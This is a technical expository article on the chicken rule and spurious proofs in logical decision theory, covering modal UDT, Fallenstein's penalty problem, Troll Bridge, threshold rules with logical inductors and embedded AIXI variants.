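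The post begins with a simple agent that acts if PA proves that acting leads to a good outcome, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the outcome is good exactly when the agent does nothing. Then "if it acts, the outcome is good" is equivalent to "it does not act", so the agent acts exactly when PA proves that it does not act. The agent therefore follows the chicken rule, even though its program does not include the rule explicitly. It follows that the agent acts only if PA is inconsistent, as we found for the first action that an agent with the chicken rule checks. PA is consistent, so the agent does nothing and the outcome is good.

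Modal UDT extends this to any finite number of actions and outcomes, with the outcomes ranked from best to worst. It finds every sentence of the form "if A takes a, the outcome is o" that PA proves, and takes the action that appears with the best outcome. A fixed order settles ties, and if PA proves no such sentence, the agent takes a default action. One can also write it as a search:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
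2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order.
3. Take the first action for which PA proves that it brings that outcome.
4. If the search finds nothing, take the default action.

With one yes-or-no action and one outcome that is either good or bad, the whole agent fits into a formula. Let a stand for "the agent acts" and o for "the outcome is good". Then a is true exactly when

□(a → o) or (□(a → not o) and not □(not a → o)).

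The agent acts if PA proves that acting brings the good outcome. It also acts if PA proves that acting brings the bad outcome but does not prove that refraining brings the good one. Acting comes first in the order, so the agent chooses it over refraining when both options are bad.

If PA proves that the agent will not act, it also proves "if the agent acts, the outcome is good", so the agent acts. If PA proves that the agent will act, it also proves "if the agent does not act, the outcome is good", so the agent refrains unless PA also proves that acting brings the good outcome. The agent therefore does what PA proves it will do only when PA proves that it will act and that the outcome will be good.

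In a comment under the post, Fallenstein explained why the 2011 agent needed a separate rule. That agent looks for only one utility for each action. If PA rules out an action, the agent may find a low utility for it and stop looking. Modal UDT considers every outcome that PA proves for an action, and if PA rules the action out, these include the best outcome. Fallenstein had learned from Will Sawin that an agent could play chicken implicitly, and thought that Sawin credited the idea to Slepnev.

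### The best outcome or no spurious proofs

Fallenstein found that modal UDT leaves some spurious conditionals provable, though Slepnev had at first written that it makes them unprovable. Suppose that the only outcomes in five-and-ten are getting $10 and getting $5, and that the agent considers taking the ten before taking the five. It first checks whether PA proves that taking the ten brings $10. PA does, so the agent takes the ten. This computation is short, and PA can prove its result, which is that the agent takes the ten and not the five. PA therefore also proves the spurious conditional that if the agent takes the five, it gets $10.

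Fallenstein's corrected statement is that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious proofs, so any spurious proofs it finds do no harm. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, it also proves that this action brings the best outcome on the list, and the search ends in its first round. The agent then takes an action that PA has proved to bring the best outcome, and since PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome. One commenter concluded that only the malignant spurious proofs need to be eliminated. Slepnev accepted the correction, and the post now says only that spurious proofs never lead to a worse outcome.

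The same correction applies to Benson-Tilsen's agent when it starts with the highest possible utility and breaks ties in favor of the ten. PA proves that this agent takes the ten, so the agent also records a spurious utility of 10 for taking the five. If it starts with ∞ instead, it never records a spurious value, because if it did, it would take an action that PA proves it does not take.

If modal UDT considers the ten first, PA can prove that it takes the ten. PA cannot prove this of an agent with the explicit chicken rule, even when that agent does take the ten.

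*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the uncorrected version, that PA can never rule out any option for an agent of this kind. The five-and-ten problem is a counterexample when the agent considers the ten first. Soares and Fallenstein's shorter conference paper from the same year gives the corrected either/or statement.

The argument derives this result from the consistency of PA, but consistency alone is not enough. Suppose the agent uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and its list of outcomes starts with $20, although neither bill is worth that much. The agent considers the ten before the five. This system proves that it proves everything, so it proves that the agent's first question gets the answer yes and that the agent takes the ten. It therefore proves that the agent does not take the five, and so proves that taking the five brings $20.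 It does not prove that taking the ten brings $20, because that would make it inconsistent. So the agent takes the five. It acts on a spurious proof and misses the best outcome, as the agent with the explicit rule also did with this system.

### Outcomes that no action brings

If no action brings the outcome at the top of the list, and PA is sound, PA cannot rule out any action. An example is the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, for which Soares and Fallenstein used payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The players always make the same move, so neither gets 3. If PA ruled out cooperating or defecting, the agent would take an action that PA had proved to bring 3, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So the search finds no proof that an action brings 3. It moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating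 brings it, and the agent cooperates. A programmer can get the same protection in any problem by adding an impossible outcome at the top of the list, which works like the ∞ in Benson-Tilsen's model.

A blackmail problem in Soares and Fallenstein's longer paper shows where the implicit rule takes effect when the best outcome is available. A researcher has the agent's source code and can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher wants to avoid the damage, so releases the virus only if the agent is going to pay. The agent's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, from best to worst.

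The agent first looks for a proof that paying brings 0. PA proves that paying brings −100, because the researcher blackmails an agent that pays. If PA also proved that paying brings 0, it would prove that the agent does not pay. But the agent would pay as soon as it found that proof, and PA can prove this too, so PA would be inconsistent. There is therefore no such proof, and the agent next looks for a proof that refusing brings 0. PA proves this, since the researcher examines the same program and does not release the virus against an agent that refuses. The agent therefore refuses and loses nothing.

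Soares and Fallenstein inferred directly from the blackmail that PA has no proof that paying brings 0. This inference is not valid on its own, because if PA proved that the agent refuses, it would also prove that paying brings 0, or any other amount. PA has no proof that the agent refuses, because the agent would respond to such a proof by paying.

### Problems in which PA is too weak

Benson-Tilsen assumed that PA proves what outcome each action leads to. If it doesn't, modal UDT may take its default action. Searching for proofs in a stronger system can remove this difficulty. Suppose that the agent and the problem are both written in provability logic, and that PA proves that the outcome depends only on the action. Then for some n, an agent that searches for proofs in PA+n, and not just in PA, gets an outcome as good as any agent could get in that problem.

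The proof uses the theorem about assumptions of the form "not □ⁿ⊥", which shows that PA+n settles which outcome each action brings when n is large enough for the problem. The search therefore stops by the time it reaches the best available outcome. It cannot stop earlier because PA+n is sound, so if PA+n proved that an action brings a better outcome, the agent would get that outcome, but no action brings it.

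### Advice to a program that ignores it

The implicit rule works because the agent does what the search recommends. Soares and Fallenstein showed what can happen otherwise, using a program that always returns Low in a world where High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Suppose the best-first search is used to find what this program should have done, and it considers Medium before High. PA proves that the program does not return Medium, so it also proves that if the program returns Medium, the outcome is worth 3. The search therefore recommends Medium, although High would be worth more.

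If the program followed the recommendation, it would return Medium, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The program instead ignores the recommendation and returns Low, so PA stays sound and the bad recommendation remains. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a reason to doubt that "if A = a, then ..." in formal logic correctly expresses what would happen if A took a. They asked how complex a program must be before it makes sense to ask what it would have achieved by choosing differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

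The post *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a test for such cases. An action leads to an outcome if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the program won't take the action. For the program that always returns Low, the test gives an answer for Low but none for Medium or High, which is at least better than a wrong answer.

Applied to modal UDT, the test shows that the agent takes the best action whenever every action has exactly one outcome in this sense. The post adds a second case to allow for the missing explicit rule. PA may rule out an action of modal UDT, which then has no outcome in this sense, but only if the agent gets the best outcome on the list. (An action can also pass the test and still have the wrong outcome attached to it, which is how modal UDT fails on one problem.)

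### Whether the rule has gone

In the comments under the 2014 post, Slepnev said that the chicken rule of the oracle versions was now gone, and could not remember why they had needed it. Some years later, Slepnev repeated that they had found the rule unnecessary, and added that another advantage of modal UDT is that an ordinary computer can work out what it does. Slepnev also thought that this line of work had gone as far as it could, because the real world looks more like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by local rules, than like a formula of provability logic.

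Demski described the same agent as implicitly containing a sort of chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it will not take an action, it can also prove that the action brings something arbitrarily good, so it will want to take that action. Both descriptions are accurate. The programmer no longer has to write the rule, but if the agent proves that it will not take an action, it still treats that action as the best one available. Without that response, the same five-and-ten derivation would succeed. The only real change is that the rule no longer applies to an agent that is already getting the best outcome.

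The implicit version of the chicken rule needs a list of outcomes that starts with the best one. Demski considered agents that face arbitrary programs, where there may be infinitely many possible utilities. For these agents, Demski suggested a time-limited search for lower bounds on utility, much like the earlier proposal for real-valued utilities. The chicken rule is implicit in this search too, because an agent that proves it will not take an action can then prove any lower bound on that action's utility.

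### A rediscovery in 2023

In 2023 a LessWrong user published the explicit rule as a new solution to spurious proofs. The agent has no oracle. For each option, it reads proofs in order of length until it finds one that gives the option a utility. If it finds a proof that it will not take the option, it takes that option immediately. The author labelled this step "Rosser's trick", after the 1936 refinement of Gödel's theorem, and contrasted it with the remedy they already knew, choosing at random with a small probability.

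The author proved that if PA is consistent, any PA proof that the agent rejects an option is longer than the proof from which the agent gets that option's utility. As with Nesov's rule for limited searches, plain consistency is enough, but the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the genuine proof about an option has 10,000 characters and a spurious one has 8,000. The agent finds the spurious proof first and moves on. Joining the two proofs would show that the agent does not take the option, but the combined proof would have more than 18,000 characters, and the agent never searches that far.

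The author recognised that a short spurious proof could still get through, and suggested extending the search for a disproof, for example by another 100 steps. In this example, 100 steps would be far too few, because the extension has to be at least as long as the honest proof.

The post also has a tongue-in-cheek version for people, in which a person considers each option in turn and immediately does any that they conclude they would definitely not do. The author advised readers to settle on a list of acceptable options first, because a reader who concluded that they would never scream in public would then have to do it.

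Nesov replied that the idea dated from 2011, when it was called "the chicken rule". Nesov also said that the version in provability logic does not need the rule, and that a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result without an oracle. The author added a note at the top of the post saying that someone else had thought of the idea first.

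## A problem that penalises an action the agent was provably not going to take

In Newcomb's problem and five-and-ten, the chicken rule ensures that PA proves exactly one utility for each action, and that utility is correct. Benja Fallenstein found a problem with one agent and two actions in which PA also assigns exactly one outcome to each action, but it assigns the worst possible outcome to the better action, so the agent takes the other one. The error comes from how these agents work out what would happen if they took an action they are not going to take.

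### Models of PA as the worlds an agent consults

PA proves a statement exactly when it holds in every model of PA. So an agent with a provability oracle accepts "if A = a, then U = u" exactly when U returns u in every model in which A returns a. Fallenstein called these models "impossible possible worlds". The agent's output is a mathematical fact that could not have been different, but the agent still needs a range of worlds in which to examine each action, and the models of PA provide one.

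For the action the agent really takes, the ordinary natural numbers are one of these models, so the answer has to match what really happens. They are not among the models for any other action, because the agent doesn't take that action in them. The answer for those actions therefore depends only on models in which the agent takes an action it doesn't really take.

The chicken rule guarantees that A takes each action a in at least one model of PA, because in some models PA "proves" A ≠ a and the rule makes A take a. If PA proves a utility for every action, A takes an action it does not really take only in models where the rule fires. In a model where the rule does not fire, PA proves at most one utility for each action, since proofs of two would rule the action out. Real proofs exist in every model, so A compares the same utilities there as it does in reality and makes the same choice.

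Suppose an agent with the explicit rule takes the ten-dollar bill. When it considers what would happen if it took the five, it looks only at worlds in which it is "provable" that it does not take the five. This can do harm when U depends on what PA proves other than through A. In Karl's Prisoner's Dilemma, that dependence came from a second agent that searched for proofs, but Fallenstein's problem has no second agent.

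### The penalty

Action 2 always brings the middle outcome. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it brings the worst. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the world program is:

```
U():
    if A() = 2:  return 5
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 1":  return 0
    return 10
```

Let a₁ stand for "A takes action 1". The agent gets 0 exactly when a₁ and □(not a₁) are both true, and 10 exactly when a₁ is true and □(not a₁) is false. Logicians write ◊p for "PA does not refute p", which means that p holds in at least one model of PA. The agent therefore gets the best outcome exactly when a₁ and ◊a₁ are both true, meaning that it takes action 1 and it was possible for it to do so.

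No agent incurs the penalty. An agent would get 0 only if it took action 1 even though PA proves that it will not, but PA is sound, so it does not prove false statements. An agent therefore gets 10 for taking action 1 and 5 for taking action 2.

A program that always returns 1 without doing any reasoning gets 10, the best possible result. PA proves that this program returns 1 and, because PA is consistent, it does not also prove that the program fails to return 1.

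### Why modal UDT takes the middle outcome

Modal UDT searches from the best outcome to the worst. Suppose it considers action 1 before action 2. It then asks the oracle whether PA proves each of these statements, and acts on the first yes:

1. If A = 1, then U = 10.
2. If A = 2, then U = 10.
3. If A = 1, then U = 5.
4. If A = 2, then U = 5.

The fourth statement follows from the code of U, so the search always ends by then.

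Let W be the statement "if A = 1, then U = 0". Fallenstein showed by Löb's theorem that PA proves W. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves W, and that A takes action 1.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if the oracle answers yes to question 1 or question 3. So PA proves that action 1 brings 10, or that it brings 5.
3. PA also proves W, which gives action 1 a utility of 0. U returns only one number, so PA proves A ≠ 1.
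4. U returns 0 to an agent that takes action 1 when PA proves A ≠ 1. So U = 0.
5. Therefore, if PA proves W, then W is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves W.

If the agent took action 1, it would get 0 by W. U returns 0 only if PA has proved A ≠ 1, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, half of what the one-line program gets.

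W resembles the harmful theorem in five-and-ten, that taking the ten brings nothing. That theorem followed from PA's proof that the agent did not take the ten, but here PA cannot prove A ≠ 1. If it could, it would also prove that action 1 brings 10, and the agent would take action 1 after the first question. The chicken rule, which modal UDT follows implicitly, works as designed, and W still gives the wrong value.

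The wrong value comes from the models in which A takes action 1. In any such model, W implies that PA proves A ≠ 1. The answer to the first question is then yes, and PA can confirm that the agent takes action 1 as a result. PA therefore proves both A ≠ 1 and A = 1, so it is inconsistent. The agent can examine action 1 only in models where PA proves everything, including A ≠ 1, and where U imposes the penalty.

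Modal UDT and an agent with the explicit chicken rule both get 5, whichever action they consider first. In each version, the agent takes action 1 only in models where it is responding to a "proof" that it won't.

A stronger proof system helps the agent if U stays the same. Suppose modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while U still checks what PA proves. If PA proved A ≠ 1, PA+1 would prove it too, and would also prove that action 1 brings 10. The agent would then take action 1, and PA would prove that it did, making PA inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA+1, so PA+1 proves that PA does not prove A ≠ 1, and hence that action 1 brings 10. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 10. But if someone rewrites U to check what PA+1 proves, the original argument applies again and the agent gets 5. Fallenstein's result is about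 PA, but Fallenstein noted that each stronger system has a similar problem.

### Problems built against a particular agent

One possible defence of modal UDT is that every agent fails some problem designed to defeat it. Yudkowsky's alphabetical being inspects the agent's method, but a problem can defeat an agent without doing so. The LessWrong user drnickbone made this point in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, about timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's. In one of the problems, the payoff depends only on which boxes an agent takes. A predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if the simulated agent takes only that box. A real TDT agent reasons that it will act as the simulated one does, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the box is full, take both and get $1,001,000.

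Fallenstein constructed a version in provability logic, called an "evil" problem. For any agent T, the world program U computes what T does in this same problem and compares it with what the agent A does. A gets the second-best outcome if the two actions match and the best if they differ. T therefore always gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that does the opposite of T gets the best. The problem is well defined even though T's action and U depend on each other, because T refers to U only through what PA proves, and a theorem of provability logic guarantees that such definitions have exactly one solution.

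*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a way to construct a counterexample that works outside provability logic. A chooser may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box contains $2,000 if decision theory X forbids taking it, and nothing if X permits taking it.

- If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
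- If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, and someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of X who sometimes takes the opaque one.

Whoever sets up the boxes must compute what X recommends but doesn't need to know which theory the chooser follows. Skalse therefore found it hard to name a principle that would exclude the problem as unfair. One candidate is that followers of different theories face different problems, because they know different things about their own choices and hence about the boxes. A commenter on drnickbone's post made a similar objection, that everyone except the TDT agent knows they are not in the simulation. Skalse pointed out that the candidate principle would also exclude some versions of Newcomb's problem.

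Patrick LaVictoire described two problems in which an agent either acts or does nothing. The outcome is good in the first if PA proves that the agent acts, and in the second if PA proves that the agent does nothing. A program that always acts succeeds in the first, and a program that never acts succeeds in the second, but no agent written in provability logic succeeds in both. If PA were inconsistent, every question the agent asks about provability would get the answer yes, so the agent would do the same thing in both problems. For the agent to succeed in both, PA would have to prove that it acts in the first and does nothing in the second. PA would then also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

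The defence can also point out that the evil problem built against modal UDT with PA does not defeat modal UDT with a stronger theory, PA+n for large enough n, though that agent has an evil problem of its own. One commenter on Fallenstein's construction argued that an agent that wins such a problem does so by thinking for longer than the agent it beats, not by reasoning more wisely.

### A failure without a warning

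Fallenstein raised this defence and answered it by distinguishing two ways of judging an agent. We can ask whether a different agent would have done better in its place, or whether the same agent would have done better by taking a different action.

T fails its evil problem by the first standard but does as well as it can by the second. If T had returned a different action, the world program would have found that T returns it, the two would still have matched, and T would still have got the second-best outcome. Skalse considered a similar defence of a theory that recommends the transparent box. If the theory recommended the opaque box instead, its followers would get nothing, so it may be right to recommend the transparent one even though people who ignore it get more.

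This response does not work for Fallenstein's penalty problem. PA does not prove that modal UDT avoids action 1, so the condition for the penalty is false. If we keep that fact fixed and change only the action, U returns 10. To get 0, we have to suppose that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had acted differently, and an agent's choice does not seem to affect whether PA is consistent. Fallenstein relied on intuition because there was no agreed definition of what would have happened, but the intuition does not require a comparison with any other agent.

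The agent's proofs also don't reveal the error. *Third-person counterfactuals* counts an action as leading to an outcome if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent won't take the action. This test gives no answer if PA proves that the agent won't take the action, because then the agent takes it in no model of PA, or if the action has different outcomes in different models. Fallenstein called a problem "fully informative" for an agent if neither happens for any action.

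For example, suppose a problem rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. PA cannot prove the outcome of either action, so modal UDT takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. Fallenstein was willing to accept this failure because the test is inconclusive for both actions, so there is no reason to expect the agent to choose well.

The penalty problem is fully informative. PA proves that action 1 brings 0 and that action 2 brings 5, and it rules out neither action. The theorem that modal UDT takes the best action in fully informative problems therefore applies, and action 2 counts as the best. The theorem is correct if "best" means best according to the outcomes that PA assigns. Fallenstein objects that PA assigns the wrong outcome to action 1, and that both the agent and the test for judging it rely on that outcome.

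### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's Troll Bridge, which presents a result of Sam Eisenstat's as a story, an agent chooses whether to cross a bridge. Crossing safely brings 10 and staying put brings 0, but if the agent crosses and PA, the theory it reasons in, is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10. The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing brings 10, and otherwise stays put. Suppose it crosses. Then PA has proved that crossing brings 10. PA also proves that the agent found this proof and crossed, so it proves that the utility is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up. The agent therefore stays put, although PA is consistent and the bridge is safe.

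In both problems, the agent takes the better action only in models where PA is inconsistent, and these are the models in which the penalty applies. Demski objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make PA inconsistent, but not to its refusal to cross. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own system is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* contrasts Troll Bridge with problems in which an agent loses whatever it does. In Troll Bridge, the agent could cross safely. The same is true of taking action 1 in Fallenstein's problem.

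Both problems also refuted a proposal for telling real consequences from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* traces the proposal to a MIRI workshop. The proposal was that if PA has a short proof of "if p, then q", and any proof of "if p, then not q" is much longer, then q would really happen if p were true. In Fallenstein's problem, PA has a short proof that action 1 brings 0 and no proof that it does not, since the two proofs together would rule out action 1. The proposal therefore gives the wrong answer. Eisenstat's original version of Troll Bridge, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, also refutes the proposal, and it works without an oracle. If the agent searches only proofs up to some maximum length, the proof that the better action brings the penalty stays short, because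 its length grows only with the logarithm of that maximum.

Eisenstat located the mistake in the step that assumes the agent takes the better action and infers that its search for a proof must have succeeded. Fallenstein's proof makes the same inference in its second step. The inference is logically valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause, since the search determines the action. When people ask what would happen if someone acted differently, they normally keep the causes of the action fixed and change only what follows from it. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by arrows from cause to effect, one does this by cutting the arrows that lead into the action. Eisenstat noted that nobody had a good equivalent of that cut for the steps of a mathematical proof.

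## Agents that assign probabilities to their own actions

An agent that acts only on proofs has little to go on when the outcome of an action depends on chance or is too hard to derive. An agent that works with probabilities can still compare its actions in such cases. Benson-Tilsen described one with a probability distribution over complete theories of the world, each of which settles every statement, including what the agent does. To evaluate an action, the agent keeps only the theories in which it takes that action and averages the utility over them. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. The expected utility of action a is the sum, over every possible utility u, of

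u × P(A = a and U = u) / P(A = a)

The formula divides by P(A = a), so it is undefined for any action with probability 0. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of its world assigns probability 0 to every action it will not take.

Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain it will take the five. The expected utility of taking the ten is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A programmer could make the agent count undefined values as 0, but then the agent would take the five and its certainty would be correct. This is the same self-confirming mistake that a proof-searching agent makes without the chicken rule.

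### Taking any action of probability 0

If S proves that the agent will not take a, then A ≠ a holds in every complete theory that contains S, and A = a has probability 0. With the chicken rule, there is no such proof if S is sound, so the agent can assign a positive probability to A = a. Demski offered this as a reason to keep the rule.

The chicken rule allows an action to have positive probability but does not guarantee it, because a distribution can assign probability 0 to a statement that S cannot refute. In the direct analogue of the rule, the agent takes any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen objected that this may guarantee only an infinitesimal probability, above 0 but below every ordinary fraction.

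The objection concerns a framework that Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász published in 2013, in which a formal language contains a symbol for its own probability function, P. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that no expressive language can define its own truth. The loophole requires P's information about its own values to be slightly imprecise. If P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions, P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. The fractions can be as close together as we like, but P may still leave the exact value uncertain.

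*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that exact self-knowledge would lead to a contradiction, using a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to G, making P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were 1, P would assign a probability below 1 to "P(G) is less than 1" and therefore to G, making P(G) less than 1.

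Similar steps explain the infinitesimal. Suppose the agent takes the five if P(A = 5) is 0, and otherwise takes the ten.

1. Suppose P(A = 5) were positive, say 0.02. P would then be certain that this value lies between 0.01 and 0.03.
2. P would therefore be certain that the rule does not fire and that the agent takes the ten. That makes P(A = 5) equal to 0, not 0.02.
3. The same argument excludes every other positive number, so P(A = 5) is 0.
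4. P is then certain that P(A = 5) is below 1/100, below 1/1,000, and so on for every such fraction.
5. But P gives probability 0 to "P(A = 5) is exactly 0", because that statement is equivalent to "A = 5".

In the models to which P gives weight, the probability of taking the five is therefore infinitesimal but not exactly 0, so the rule does not fire. The real value of P(A = 5) is still 0, so the expected utility of taking the five is undefined. Dividing by the infinitesimal instead does not solve the problem, because the numerator is also infinitesimal and the framework allows errors of that size, so it does not guarantee that the ratio is right.

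An agent that could read the exact value of P(A = 5) would find 0 and take the five every time, even though P assigns probability 1 to it taking the ten. In the proof version, this kind of error can't happen because S is sound.

### A threshold of 1%

A threshold above 0 avoids infinitesimals. Suppose the agent works in three steps:

1. If P(A = 5) is below 1%, take the five.
2. If P(A = 10) is below 1%, take the ten.
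3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility.

Suppose also that the agent knows what each bill is worth, so that it takes the ten whenever it reaches step 3. No probability that it could give to taking the five is then accurate:

| Probability given to taking the five | What the agent does | Accurate probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | takes the five (step 1) | 100% |
| from 1% to 99% | takes the ten (step 3) | 0% |
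| above 99% | takes the ten (step 2) | 0% |

The proof version avoids this problem because a formal system can leave "A = 5" undecided, whereas a probability function must assign the statement a probability, and any probability it assigns here is wrong.

In Christiano and colleagues' framework, P(A = 5) is exactly 1%. The *Walkthrough* shows that any sentence equivalent to "my probability is below p" has probability exactly p. If P assigned it a higher value, P would also have to assign it 0, and if P assigned it a lower value, P would also have to assign it 1. Both expected utilities are now defined and correct, at 5 and 10. The rule applies only to probabilities below 1%, so an agent that reads the exact value takes the ten. If the rule applied to probabilities of "1% or less", P(A = 5) would still be 1%, but the agent would take the five every time.

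### Learning over many rounds

Christiano and colleagues proved that a suitable P exists, but their proof gives no way to compute it. A predictor that can run has to revise its probabilities as it gets more data. Suppose the agent faces five-and-ten repeatedly, and the predictor uses the share of earlier rounds in which the agent took the five. If the agent takes the five in round 1, the share falls to 1/101 after 101 rounds, just below 1%, so the agent takes the five in round 102. It does so again in rounds 202 and 302. The predictor's estimate stays close to 1%, which is about how often the agent takes the five.

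A better predictor would detect the pattern and predict the five in round 402, but if it gave the five a high probability, the agent would take the ten. If it then gave the five a probability near zero in the next round, the agent would take the five. To do well over many rounds, the predictor has to keep its probability so close to the 1% threshold that it can't predict which side the probability will fall on.

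*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that a logical inductor learns to do this. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily. The probabilities are prices in a market, set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Given a series of sentences of the form "this sentence's probability today is below p", the probabilities the inductor assigns to them converge to p.

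The paper illustrates this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 tomorrow morning, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your confidence in it should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your confidence in it should rise. You end up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it.

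### Why the agent has to take the action

Learning does not solve the five-and-ten problem without some version of the chicken rule. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considered an agent that asks a logical inductor for the expected utility of taking each bill and takes the better one. For some logical inductors, this agent ends up always taking the five. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the five brings its true value and that taking the ten brings nothing. The first bet is correct, and the second is void whenever the agent takes the five, so the trader never loses money and can make the same bets in every round. Like a spurious proof, the bet on the ten keeps the agent from taking the ten, which would expose the error.

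Garrabrant then added the threshold rule as an analogue of the chicken rule. The agent now takes each bill at least occasionally, so anyone who bets that the ten is worthless eventually loses money. The agent learns to take the ten in all but a small fraction of rounds, and the threshold determines that fraction.

A commenter asked whether adding traders who keep the probability of every action above the threshold would be enough, without changing the agent's actions. Sam Eisenstat replied that it would not, because a conditional bet is void unless its condition is met. The misleading trader would lose money only if the agent sometimes actually took the ten, however high the market probability of that action.

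Eisenstat also observed that an agent can solve the five-and-ten problem without the threshold. An inductor that respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved would value both bills correctly. Five-and-ten is a simple stand-in for harder problems, in which the agent cannot prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience.

### What the agent pays

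In the proof version, the rule never fires if S is sound, so the agent loses no money to it. With a 1% threshold, the agent takes the five in about one round in a hundred and averages $9.95 instead of $10. If the inferior action lost a million dollars, the rule would cost about $10,000 per round. Garrabrant warned that even a small chance of a disastrous action is a serious problem for an agent that makes many decisions. A lower threshold reduces the cost but slows learning. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent would observe the payoff of taking the five in about one round in a million.

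Evidence about an action the agent thinks is worse can also be misleading, because it comes only from rounds in which the agent acted against its own judgement. Soares and Fallenstein gave an example in which an agent takes the best action only if cosmic rays have damaged it. If it takes this action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the action looks bad even though it would be the best choice for an undamaged agent. They concluded that making the agent uncertain about its action gives the formula a value, but not necessarily the right one.

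With the threshold rule, the agent takes the action in those rounds because the action's probability fell too low, and a predictor of about the same power cannot predict when this will happen. Garrabrant showed why this matters by adding a bonus of up to 100 to five-and-ten. The bonus grows with the probability that the predictor, which is the agent's own logical inductor, assigns to the agent taking the five. An agent that reliably took the five would get nearly the whole bonus. But in each round the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes, so the agent learns that the ten is worth 5 more. It comes to take the ten almost every time and loses the bonus. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, and there an agent with the proof version of the rule takes one box.

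The threshold rule also prevents cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating. When the rule makes the agent defect, the opponent does not foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets the highest payoff and learns to defect more often. The opponent then starts to expect defection, but the agent treats that expectation as unrelated to its own choice.

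A much more powerful predictor removes this particular difficulty because it can predict when the rule will apply. In the problem with the bonus, the predictor would then expect the agent to take the five in the unusual rounds when it does so, and the agent would learn that taking the five goes with the bonus.

### Choosing beliefs that never reach zero

In 2025 work on agents that predict their own actions, the programmer gives the agent starting beliefs under which every action has a positive probability. Unlike the threshold rule, this approach doesn't force the agent to take an action because it is improbable.

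Much of this work modifies AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, which considers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. The original AIXI assigns probabilities to its observations but not to its actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a version that predicts both. Its starting distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by 0.

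This does not guarantee that the agent learns the consequences of its actions. Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment that returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never settles on the correct prediction. No computer program can generate such a sequence, and it is not known whether the agent's own choices could produce one. A standard correction that makes the probabilities sum to 1 removes the failure in deterministic environments.

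*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent's beliefs to have a "grain of uncertainty", which gives every possible policy a well-defined value. The paper also proves that the agent's predictions become accurate if its starting beliefs give enough weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. But the theorem covers only histories that occur, so it does not ensure accurate predictions about actions the agent never takes.

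*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) likewise relies on starting beliefs that give no action a probability of 0, and leaves open what happens when learning drives an action's probability very close to 0. One of its results resembles the effect of a threshold. If hardware faults give every action some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimates of what its actions lead to converge to the correct values. These faults occur regardless of what the agent predicts, whereas the threshold rule applies only when a probability is too low.

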